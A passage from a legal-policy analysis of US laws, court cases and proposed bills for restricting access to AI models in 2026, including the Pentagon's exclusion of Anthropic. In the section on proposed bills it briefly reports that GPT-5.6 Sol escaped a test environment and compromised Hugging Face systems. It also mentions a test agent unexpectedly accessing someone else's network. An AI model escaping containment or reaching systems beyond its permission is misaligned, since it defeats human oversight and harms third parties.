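Besides export law, American officials could use several other laws to change who has access to an AI model. The president can regulate foreign transactions in an emergency, the Defense Department can exclude a supplier it distrusts, and prosecutors can charge people who break into computers. Congress wrote these laws for other purposes, mostly decades ago. None gives officials a clear way to stop an American company from selling a model to Americans.

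| Power | Trigger | Could reach | Could not reach | Use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Services and investments involving foreigners | Purely domestic sales; "informational materials" | Limits on investment in Chinese AI |
| Executive Order 13873 | Risky technology from a foreign adversary | Chinese models offered in the US | Exports of American models | None known against a model |
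| Defense Production Act: priority orders | National defence need | Supply to the government | Most sales to the public | Threatened against Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Defense Production Act: information demands | Need for information to carry out the act | Test results and training plans | The release itself | Reporting rule, 2023 to 2025 |
| Defense Production Act: voluntary agreements | Finding of a possible threat to national defence | Joint action by competitors | Companies that decline | None known |
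| Supply-chain exclusion | Risk of sabotage or manipulation | Government purchases | Everyone else's purchases | Anthropic, since March 2026 |
| Patent secrecy order | Patent application that could harm national security | Disclosure of the invention | Use of a model; unpatented secrets | Unknown |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons information | Possibly a model's answers | Cyber and biological information | No known case |
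| Computer crime law | Unauthorised access or damage | Attackers and intruders | The release of a model | Enforcement priority since June 2026 |

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The administration may then regulate or block transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

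Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the Treasury could forbid the service itself, so it would not have to show that a chat with Fable 5 transfers the model. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review. But a rule under IEEPA requires a foreign interest, so it could not directly stop Anthropic from serving Americans. The Treasury's sanctions office also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter that Commerce used in June.

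A larger obstacle is the Berman Amendment of 1988, which bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and news feeds. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Legion LegalTech raised the same exception in its abandoned lawsuit over Fable 5.

The exception may protect exports of model weights more than chatbot conversations, even though a company can cut off a conversation and nobody can reverse an export of weights. The Treasury reads the exception as protecting material that already exists, so an American can sell a finished film to a buyer in Iran but cannot make one to order. Because a chatbot writes its answers on request, the Treasury has a good argument that the exception does not cover them. Weights exist before anyone asks for them and are easier to describe as information.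 The exception does not cover material that export law already controls on certain security grounds, but weights lost their own entry on the control list in November.

The Treasury has used IEEPA on AI, but only to restrict investment. Since January 2025, it has barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019, also relies on IEEPA. It lets the Commerce Department block transactions in information technology from companies controlled by a foreign adversary when the technology poses an undue risk. The department used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. According to Harvard Law Review, the order is a poor fit for Fable 5 because its drafters had imports in mind and Anthropic is American.

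The order would fit a Chinese model much better. Commerce could try to bar Moonshot from offering hosted access to Kimi K3 in the United States. It could do far less about the open weights, because Americans can keep running copies they have already downloaded. The Berman Amendment also covers imports, so anyone sued for distributing the weights could invoke it.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues that presidents of both parties have since turned the law into a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. The parts relevant to AI let the president place priority orders, demand information and approve agreements between competitors.

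A company that receives a priority order must accept it and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which might include computing power. These powers are better suited to getting a model for the government than to keeping it from others. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. The chips that run a model may be scarce, but the model is not, because a company can give one more customer access without taking it away from another.

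At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth warned that the department might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without those limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives this account in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

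Hegseth chose a different law three days later, so no court has decided whether this would have worked. Anthropic would have had a reasonable defence, because the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were regular terms and that it had never sold a version without them. The Pentagon could have replied that it was ordering the same model and rejecting only a policy on its use.

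The power to demand information would be more useful for access control. President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report their training plans, security measures and safety-test results. A future president could revive that requirement and make companies hand over test results that they can decline to share under Executive Order 14409. Officials would learn about a dangerous model before its release, but they would need another power to delay the release.

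Most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it, and the same expiry clause covers priority orders, information demands and federal funding. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) shows that the administration was still announcing new funding under the act in October, so it evidently treats the funding power as in force, and probably the other two as well.

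The Defense Production Act's section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date. It lets competitors work together on a government-approved plan and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence. Trump made a finding in almost the same words on 11 June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, but it concerned munitions and supply chains, and there is no sign of a similar finding for AI.

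### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

An agency can refuse to buy an AI model, and some laws also let it bar its contractors from including the model in what they supply. Others can still use the model, but the developer can lose enough money to influence its decisions. The Pentagon used this pressure to try to widen its own access to Claude.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Amodei publicly refused the day before. On the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Anthropic told the court that these measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

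The formal designation, dated 3 March, rested on two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, for example by hiding harmful functions in it. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from systems used for purposes such as intelligence or weapons, but not from the rest of the government. The broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers risks from "any person", not just an adversary, and includes attempts to "manipulate" a product's design.

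A company that wants to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 act must petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to bring cases in two courts, and it filed both on 9 March.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the 2010 statute was aimed at covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The court also had unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot change or switch off a model after delivering it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

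The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its rules call for a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but the four-page assessment came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, and also found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights.

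On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act, holding by two votes to one that the department could exclude Claude from its supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing authorised national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech (Reason, 2026, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the company fitted the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk.

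The different definitions explain part of this split, but the courts also saw the danger differently. Evidence that Anthropic cannot access a model after delivery is a good answer to fears of remote interference, but it does not rule out that Anthropic might train its next model to refuse some military tasks. On that concern, the company's better answer is that the Pentagon and its contractors test every new model before using it. These tests could miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations, but that is true of any company's model.

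CCIA, a technology industry group, criticises the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors unsure what counts as a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary to define key terms when the act's history points to other kinds of threat. Both criticisms matter for access control because, if refusing a customer's terms can make a supplier a security risk, an AI company has less freedom to restrict how the government uses a dangerous model.

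For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. It cannot enforce the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no statutory basis. Lin's ruling also stops several other agencies from carrying out Trump's order, though they can still end contracts lawfully.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but they show that the full court is willing to step in.

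The designation did little to keep Mythos out of the government. By mid-April the White House was negotiating to use Mythos Preview across federal agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Three days later, Axios reported that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was already using it. The Pentagon had given its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so the NSA was not necessarily breaking the rules. But it is odd to adopt a supplier's newest model during a phase-out supposedly meant to prevent sabotage.

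The NSA lost some access to Mythos 5 in June, when the Commerce Department put the model under export control. Some analysts learned that they could no longer use it, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), although the agency may have kept earlier versions. The order concerned foreign users, but it interrupted American intelligence work that the Pentagon's blacklist had not affected.

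### Secrecy orders, nuclear data and computer crime

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security. The order also withholds the patent. It lasts up to a year and can be renewed. An inventor who violates the order can lose the patent rights and go to prison.

A secrecy order could block publication of a new training method, but only if the company had applied for a patent. AI companies can instead protect their methods as trade secrets, and a patent application does not need to include a model's weights. A secrecy order also would not stop customers from using the finished model. The public cannot tell whether any current orders cover AI, because the inventions are secret.

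The Atomic Energy Act covers a much smaller field but has wider reach within it. It defines "restricted data" as information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material such as enriched uranium, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies no matter who creates the information. If an AI model worked out the design of a bomb component from public physics, its answer could be restricted data even though nobody had leaked a secret.

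The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to communicate restricted data with reason to believe it will be used to harm the United States, and it lets the government ask a court to stop a disclosure. This gives AI companies a strong legal reason to filter answers about nuclear weapons. But prosecutors would struggle to show that a company knew what its model would tell a particular user. No equivalent law covers software exploits or dangerous viruses, so officials lack these powers over most of the AI capabilities that worried them in 2026.

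Computer crime law covers cyberattacks directly, and section 4 of Executive Order 14409 makes AI-assisted break-ins an enforcement priority. As published in the Federal Register, the section includes people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully and then use it for a crime, but it creates no new offence. Finding a flaw in one's own copy of a program is not breaking into anyone's computer, and neither is releasing a model that can find it.

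The same laws can protect a company's own access restrictions. The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview by guessing where a vendor hosted it may have committed computer intrusion, because they had no permission to use it. An applicant who used forged documents to join a trusted access programme might face identity or wire fraud charges.

Prosecutors would have more trouble with a paying customer who jailbreaks a public model. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person with permission to use part of a computer system does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using that part for a forbidden purpose. The government could argue that a filter restricts access to part of the model, but a request in ordinary English looks little like opening a locked folder. Prosecuting an AI developer whose test agent unexpectedly accesses someone else's network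 would be harder still, since the main offences require intent or knowledge.

### Agreements between companies to hold back a model

A company worried about the dangers of its new model can hold it back, but rivals may release something similar and take its customers. The companies could all agree to wait, but this is legally risky under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic can lawfully decide on its own to delay a model until March. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise each other to do so, their customers lose the competition that might have brought them a better model in January.

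Good motives are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that it is for Congress to decide whether competition is good or bad for safety. AI companies could argue that a short delay to fix a specific flaw improves the product, but a general agreement to slow down would look much more like the engineers' case.

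On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, so even a doubtful claim is a serious threat to companies with so many customers.

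The subscribers will need to prove that an agreement existed. Competitors can hold the same opinion, and even behave the same way, without having agreed to. Public calls for a slowdown by several executives are therefore weak evidence by themselves, particularly if their companies keep releasing models. The case would be much stronger if private messages showed one company offering to delay a model if another did the same.

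The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of cooperation. Companies can usually share technical details of a jailbreak or write a common scale for rating its severity without much antitrust risk. The risk rises sharply if they also agree not to sell any model above a certain score, or not to serve a particular group of customers.

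Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker to write than a law, and it avoids giving a few large companies a broad licence to cooperate against smaller rivals. But guidance mainly sets out when the government will not sue companies, so it would not have stopped the subscribers from filing their case.

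A White House request does not give companies immunity from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials knew of it and approved, because the companies had not used the procedure Congress provided. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 carried fairly little antitrust risk because officials asked only one company to wait. If officials asked three competitors to agree on a release date, the companies could still face private lawsuits. The September accord carries less risk because it covers monitoring and audits and sets no release dates.

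The Defense Production Act's section on voluntary agreements provides the kind of procedure that the companies in the 1940 case lacked. The act counts protection of critical infrastructure as national defence, so an agreement to delay a model's release while utilities patch their systems could plausibly qualify. The Attorney General would have to find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not achieve the same purpose. Officials would supervise the meetings, and the government would publish the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

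Trump could therefore grant much of what Amodei wants without a new exemption from Congress. Companies would still have to prove in court that they had acted within the approved plan, and any developer could decline to join and release its model first.

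## What the Constitution and administrative law allow

A restriction on an AI model can fail in court even if the agency that imposed it can cite a statute. The company or its customers can argue that the restriction violates free speech, that Congress never granted such broad power, or that officials did not follow a fair procedure. The Supreme Court has not decided whether an AI model or its answers count as speech under the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government required a licence to export encryption software and treated posting it on the internet as an export.

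### The encryption cases

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper, source code and English instructions. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and said Bernstein needed a licence to export any of the three. Bernstein sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did rather than what it expressed, but the majority held that code does not lose its constitutional protection just because it also performs a function.

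The majority ruled only on source code and said that much software is surely not expressive. In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Lawyers still cite the withdrawn opinion, but it binds no court. The government then loosened its rules, and in 2003 a judge ended the case by finding that Bernstein had no standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

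Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter without a licence but said an electronic copy would need one if it contained controlled code. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code. Unlike the Bernstein opinion, this one is still in force. But the court also said that national security can outweigh speech, and that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would directly reduce it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that standard.

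The digital-rights group EFF, which fought the encryption rules, now applies the slogan "code is speech" to the June export controls on Anthropic's models. The two cases give a strong claim to a researcher who wants to publish a training algorithm, since engineers write, read and discuss such code. They help Anthropic much less because the June letter restricted a running service, not the publication of code.

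### Weights, answers and use

Model weights are a poor fit for these precedents. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that even a skilled engineer cannot read them, so they resemble the object code that a computer runs. An expert can learn something from weights, but the legal scholar Orin Kerr's criticism of the Junger decision suggests that this does not make them speech. He argued that handing over a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but this does not make the padlock speech. The First Amendment would apply if a developer published weights as a protest against AI regulation, although Rozenshtein thinks the government could still win if its purpose was important and unrelated to the message.

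Even if weights are not speech, people may have a right to use the model. Rozenshtein notes that the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is unprotected, but adds that most people use AI models over the internet and don't need the weights. In 2024 this was a reason to let the government control weights, because most people could still use the models without them. The June letter cut off hosted access instead, so the same reasoning now favours users.

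An AI model's ordinary answers have the best claim to First Amendment protection. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies partly on the right to receive information. The Supreme Court used that right in 1965 to strike down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda mailed to them from abroad. Barthold also argues that a company exercises editorial control when it chooses training data and guardrails, as social media companies do when they select posts. This argument is weaker, because the company does not know what its model will tell a particular user. One opposing view is that speech requires a speaker who means something by it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's death was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case.

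The government's best reply is that it can restrict even protected speech for a strong enough reason. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations, without requiring proof of a planned attack. In January 2025, the Court upheld a law that would shut down TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government could add that a working exploit is far more dangerous than a lesson in petitioning, and that foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights of their own. But in both cases Congress had passed a law aimed at specific foreign threats, whereas the June letter covered every foreign national and effectively cut off Americans too.

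A rule's wording would also affect how strictly courts review it. A rule that forbids a model to discuss exploits singles out a subject, so courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A rule based on measured hacking ability is more likely to face the easier test from Junger. This distinction is open to challenge, because officials measure that ability largely from what the model writes.

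### The hydrogen bomb article

Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, in *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works.

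The writer, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The judge thought the article might help a country build the bomb sooner, and that wrongly allowing publication could be far worse than wrongly delaying it. The Atomic Energy Act also expressly allowed the government to seek such an order, while no statute had in the Pentagon Papers case. Six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

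This one trial-court decision is the best precedent for blocking a model because of what it might reveal. It would apply most naturally to a model that could explain how to build a weapon of mass destruction. It offers much weaker support for blocking a model over software exploits, which are usually less destructive and aren't covered by any equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. The way the case ended also hurts the government's position, because an order against one publisher achieves little once the same information is available elsewhere. Anthropic's evidence that other models could reproduce Amazon's findings would therefore matter in court.

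### What a licensing scheme would need

Requiring a licence to speak is a prior restraint, but courts allow some licensing schemes with strict safeguards. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, required the censor to act within a short, fixed time and to go to court to justify any ban, with prompt court review. Other decisions require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the speaker.

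| Safeguard | Encryption rules in the 1990s | June 2026 letter | Preview under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear standard | "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests" | None stated | Classified threshold; no criteria for choosing partners |
| Fixed deadline | 90 days, but none after referral to the president | No end date | 30 days for the government; none for the partner stage |
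| Court review | None for final licensing decisions | Very limited | The order creates no enforceable rights |
| Government must go to court | No | No | No, but participation is formally voluntary |

The encryption rules failed these tests in Bernstein, and the June letter would probably fail them too if a court treated access to Fable 5 as protected speech. The government could reply that the tests do not apply. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a city did not need Freedman's procedures for park permits, because officials granted them without regard to what anyone planned to say. A licence based only on a model's hacking ability might be treated the same way. But even park permits need clear standards and access to a court, so a secret threshold would be hard to defend.

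The government could also reply that export law covers all kinds of goods and only occasionally affects speech. It made a similar argument in Bernstein and lost, because it had written special rules for encryption software. The argument is stronger for export law as a whole than for a letter that named two AI models.

### When a request becomes a threat

Officials can also suppress speech by pressuring a company that carries it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer visited to ask what they had done in response. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but the Supreme Court held its system unconstitutional.

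The Supreme Court held unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may criticise and persuade, but may not threaten a company in order to suppress someone's speech. The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court found that this, if true, was unlawful coercion. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts usually consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

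The evidence is mixed on whether the request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 was coercive. The White House offices that made the request do not issue export licences, no explicit threat has become public, and OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which had declined to pause its own release, according to Transformer. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) and Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) share Conner's view that a company takes a real risk if it goes ahead without the government's approval.

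On these facts, a court would probably call the request persuasion. One message that mentioned Anthropic's treatment could change the result.

The government could also argue that Vullo does not apply. The case concerns threats that suppress protected speech, so OpenAI would first have to show that selling or using GPT-5.6 is protected speech. Officials could add that they were concerned about hacking, not opinions.

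Retaliation might be a better claim for Anthropic. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June controls, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon was right to exclude the company. This suggests hostility, but Hegseth's department did not issue the controls, so Anthropic would need evidence about the motives of the officials who did.

Few companies will want to sue a government that can restrict their next model. Their customers could try, but under *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) they would have to show that official pressure, rather than the company's own judgement, probably caused their loss.

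### Authority from Congress

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan that would have moved electricity generation away from coal. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

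A general licensing system for AI models would almost certainly fall under the major questions doctrine. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would immediately block a mandatory scheme without a plausible statutory basis, and that Executive Order 14409 does not cite one. The June letter cited the 2018 export act, but that act does not clearly define chatting with a model as an export.

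The government could reply that Congress expressly gave the executive power over emerging technology, and that an order about two models is far narrower than a plan for the whole electricity industry. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the major questions doctrine should not apply to national security or foreign policy, because Congress usually means to give the president flexibility in those areas. The full Court has not adopted Kavanaugh's exception. When it struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine even though the case concerned foreign trade. The doctrine is therefore a serious threat to any permanent licensing system based on export letters, but a smaller threat to a brief control on a single model.

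### Limits on court review

Before issuing a binding rule, an agency must normally publish a draft and consider public comments. Major rules also go through White House review before and after the comment period. With up to 90 days for each review and 30 to 60 days for comments, these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time spent writing the rule. By then, the developer of the AI model that prompted the rule may well have replaced it. Agencies can skip the comment period for good cause, such as an emergency, but courts interpret this exception narrowly.

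The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department from this process. It also exempts export controls from the usual court review, so an exporter cannot bring the standard claim that a decision was arbitrary. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) said that under an earlier export law, a constitutional claim was almost the only kind a court would hear. That is still largely true. A judge may also hear a claim that officials acted entirely outside their legal powers, but the Supreme Court has kept this exception very narrow. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued in June, would have faced this obstacle when it argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the act.

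The government has good reasons for wanting the exemption, which protects export controls from ordinary legal challenges. Export decisions often depend on secret intelligence, and a long court case could give a buyer time to obtain the item. But the lack of review also makes an export control more vulnerable to a free speech challenge, because prompt judicial review is one of the Freedman safeguards.

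### Ninety minutes to comply

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Courts decide whether a procedure is fair by weighing what the company stands to lose, how likely officials are to make a mistake that a better procedure would prevent, and how urgently the government needs to act.

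In an emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing later, as they do when they seize spoiled food. The government could also argue that nobody has a constitutional right to export. That argument is weaker here because Anthropic had to stop serving Americans too. The company also had a stronger interest in Fable 5 than a developer would have in an unreleased model, because Fable 5 was already on sale.

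The best precedent for Anthropic is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). The president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, even though the case concerned national security.

A shutdown at 90 minutes' notice might therefore be lawful if officials had credible evidence of an immediate danger. Keeping controls on Fable 5 for eighteen days without giving Anthropic the unclassified evidence would be harder to defend, although the two sides were talking during that time. Even if Anthropic had won on this point, the model might not have gone back on sale. In Ralls, the court ordered a fairer procedure but left the president free to reach the same decision again.

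## Proposed laws to license or block models

A court would be more likely to uphold a restriction on an AI model if Congress had clearly authorised it. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, found dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. Few of them would let the government block a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer dated 4 December, identify three proposals that would: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a draft SAFE AI Act from three House members, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

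### Permission first, or a power to block

Licensing differs most from a power to block when officials are short of staff or cannot decide, because a model that needs a licence stays off the market until officials approve it, whereas a model subject only to a blocking power can be sold unless they block it.

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would set up a licensing system, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing practice, which Conner calls de facto licensing.

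In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed to keep advanced AI systems off the market until they met federal safety criteria. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a Department of Energy testing programme that would examine a system's training data and weights and attack the model to look for weaknesses. The results would also help Congress design later rules.

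Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous or issue emergency orders to halt a model. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company might have to pay for damage even if no official had objected to the model.

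The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, which Trahan wrote with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, mostly let companies follow their own safety plans. The Commerce Department would intervene only if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*. The November revision adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself.

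The AI Kill Switch Act is one of two other proposals that do less but could pass more easily. Sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, it would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped a test environment and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face, according to the newsletter The Framework (2026).

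A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would have given the government access to new models 45 days before release, compared with a maximum of 30 days under Executive Order 14409. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the bill on 29 September, the day Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord.

### Who would test the models

The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use. A rule that covered only sales would miss the risk from internal use, since a developer can run a dangerous model on its own network for months without selling it. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

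MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private organisations instead. The July version of FRONTIER shows how that might work. It sorts developers into three tiers by computing power, revenue and spending:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks by the time it deploys the model. It must also report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer must also report catastrophic risks from its models, including those it uses only internally, and hire an auditor to certify that it follows its own safety framework.
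- For a very large developer, an independent verification organisation licensed by the government must assess whether that framework is good enough in the first place.

These checks concern the company's procedures more than any one model. A company could follow a sound procedure and still release a model with a flaw that nobody had found. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year would therefore cost at most $365 million, a small sum for Anthropic, which went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

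The best argument for private testers is that nobody yet knows how to test models properly. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. The strongest outside work comes from small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Licensing would turn these groups into an industry and attract money to the science of measurement.

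That is a good reason to pay for more testers, but a weaker reason to rely on them alone. A verifier that needs developers' business may go easy on them. The government could revoke a lax verifier's licence, but it would need skilled testers of its own to notice the laxity. Government evaluators don't have this conflict of interest, but they are scarce, and the SAFE AI Act would need far more of them than CAISI has employed so far.

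### What Anthropic has proposed

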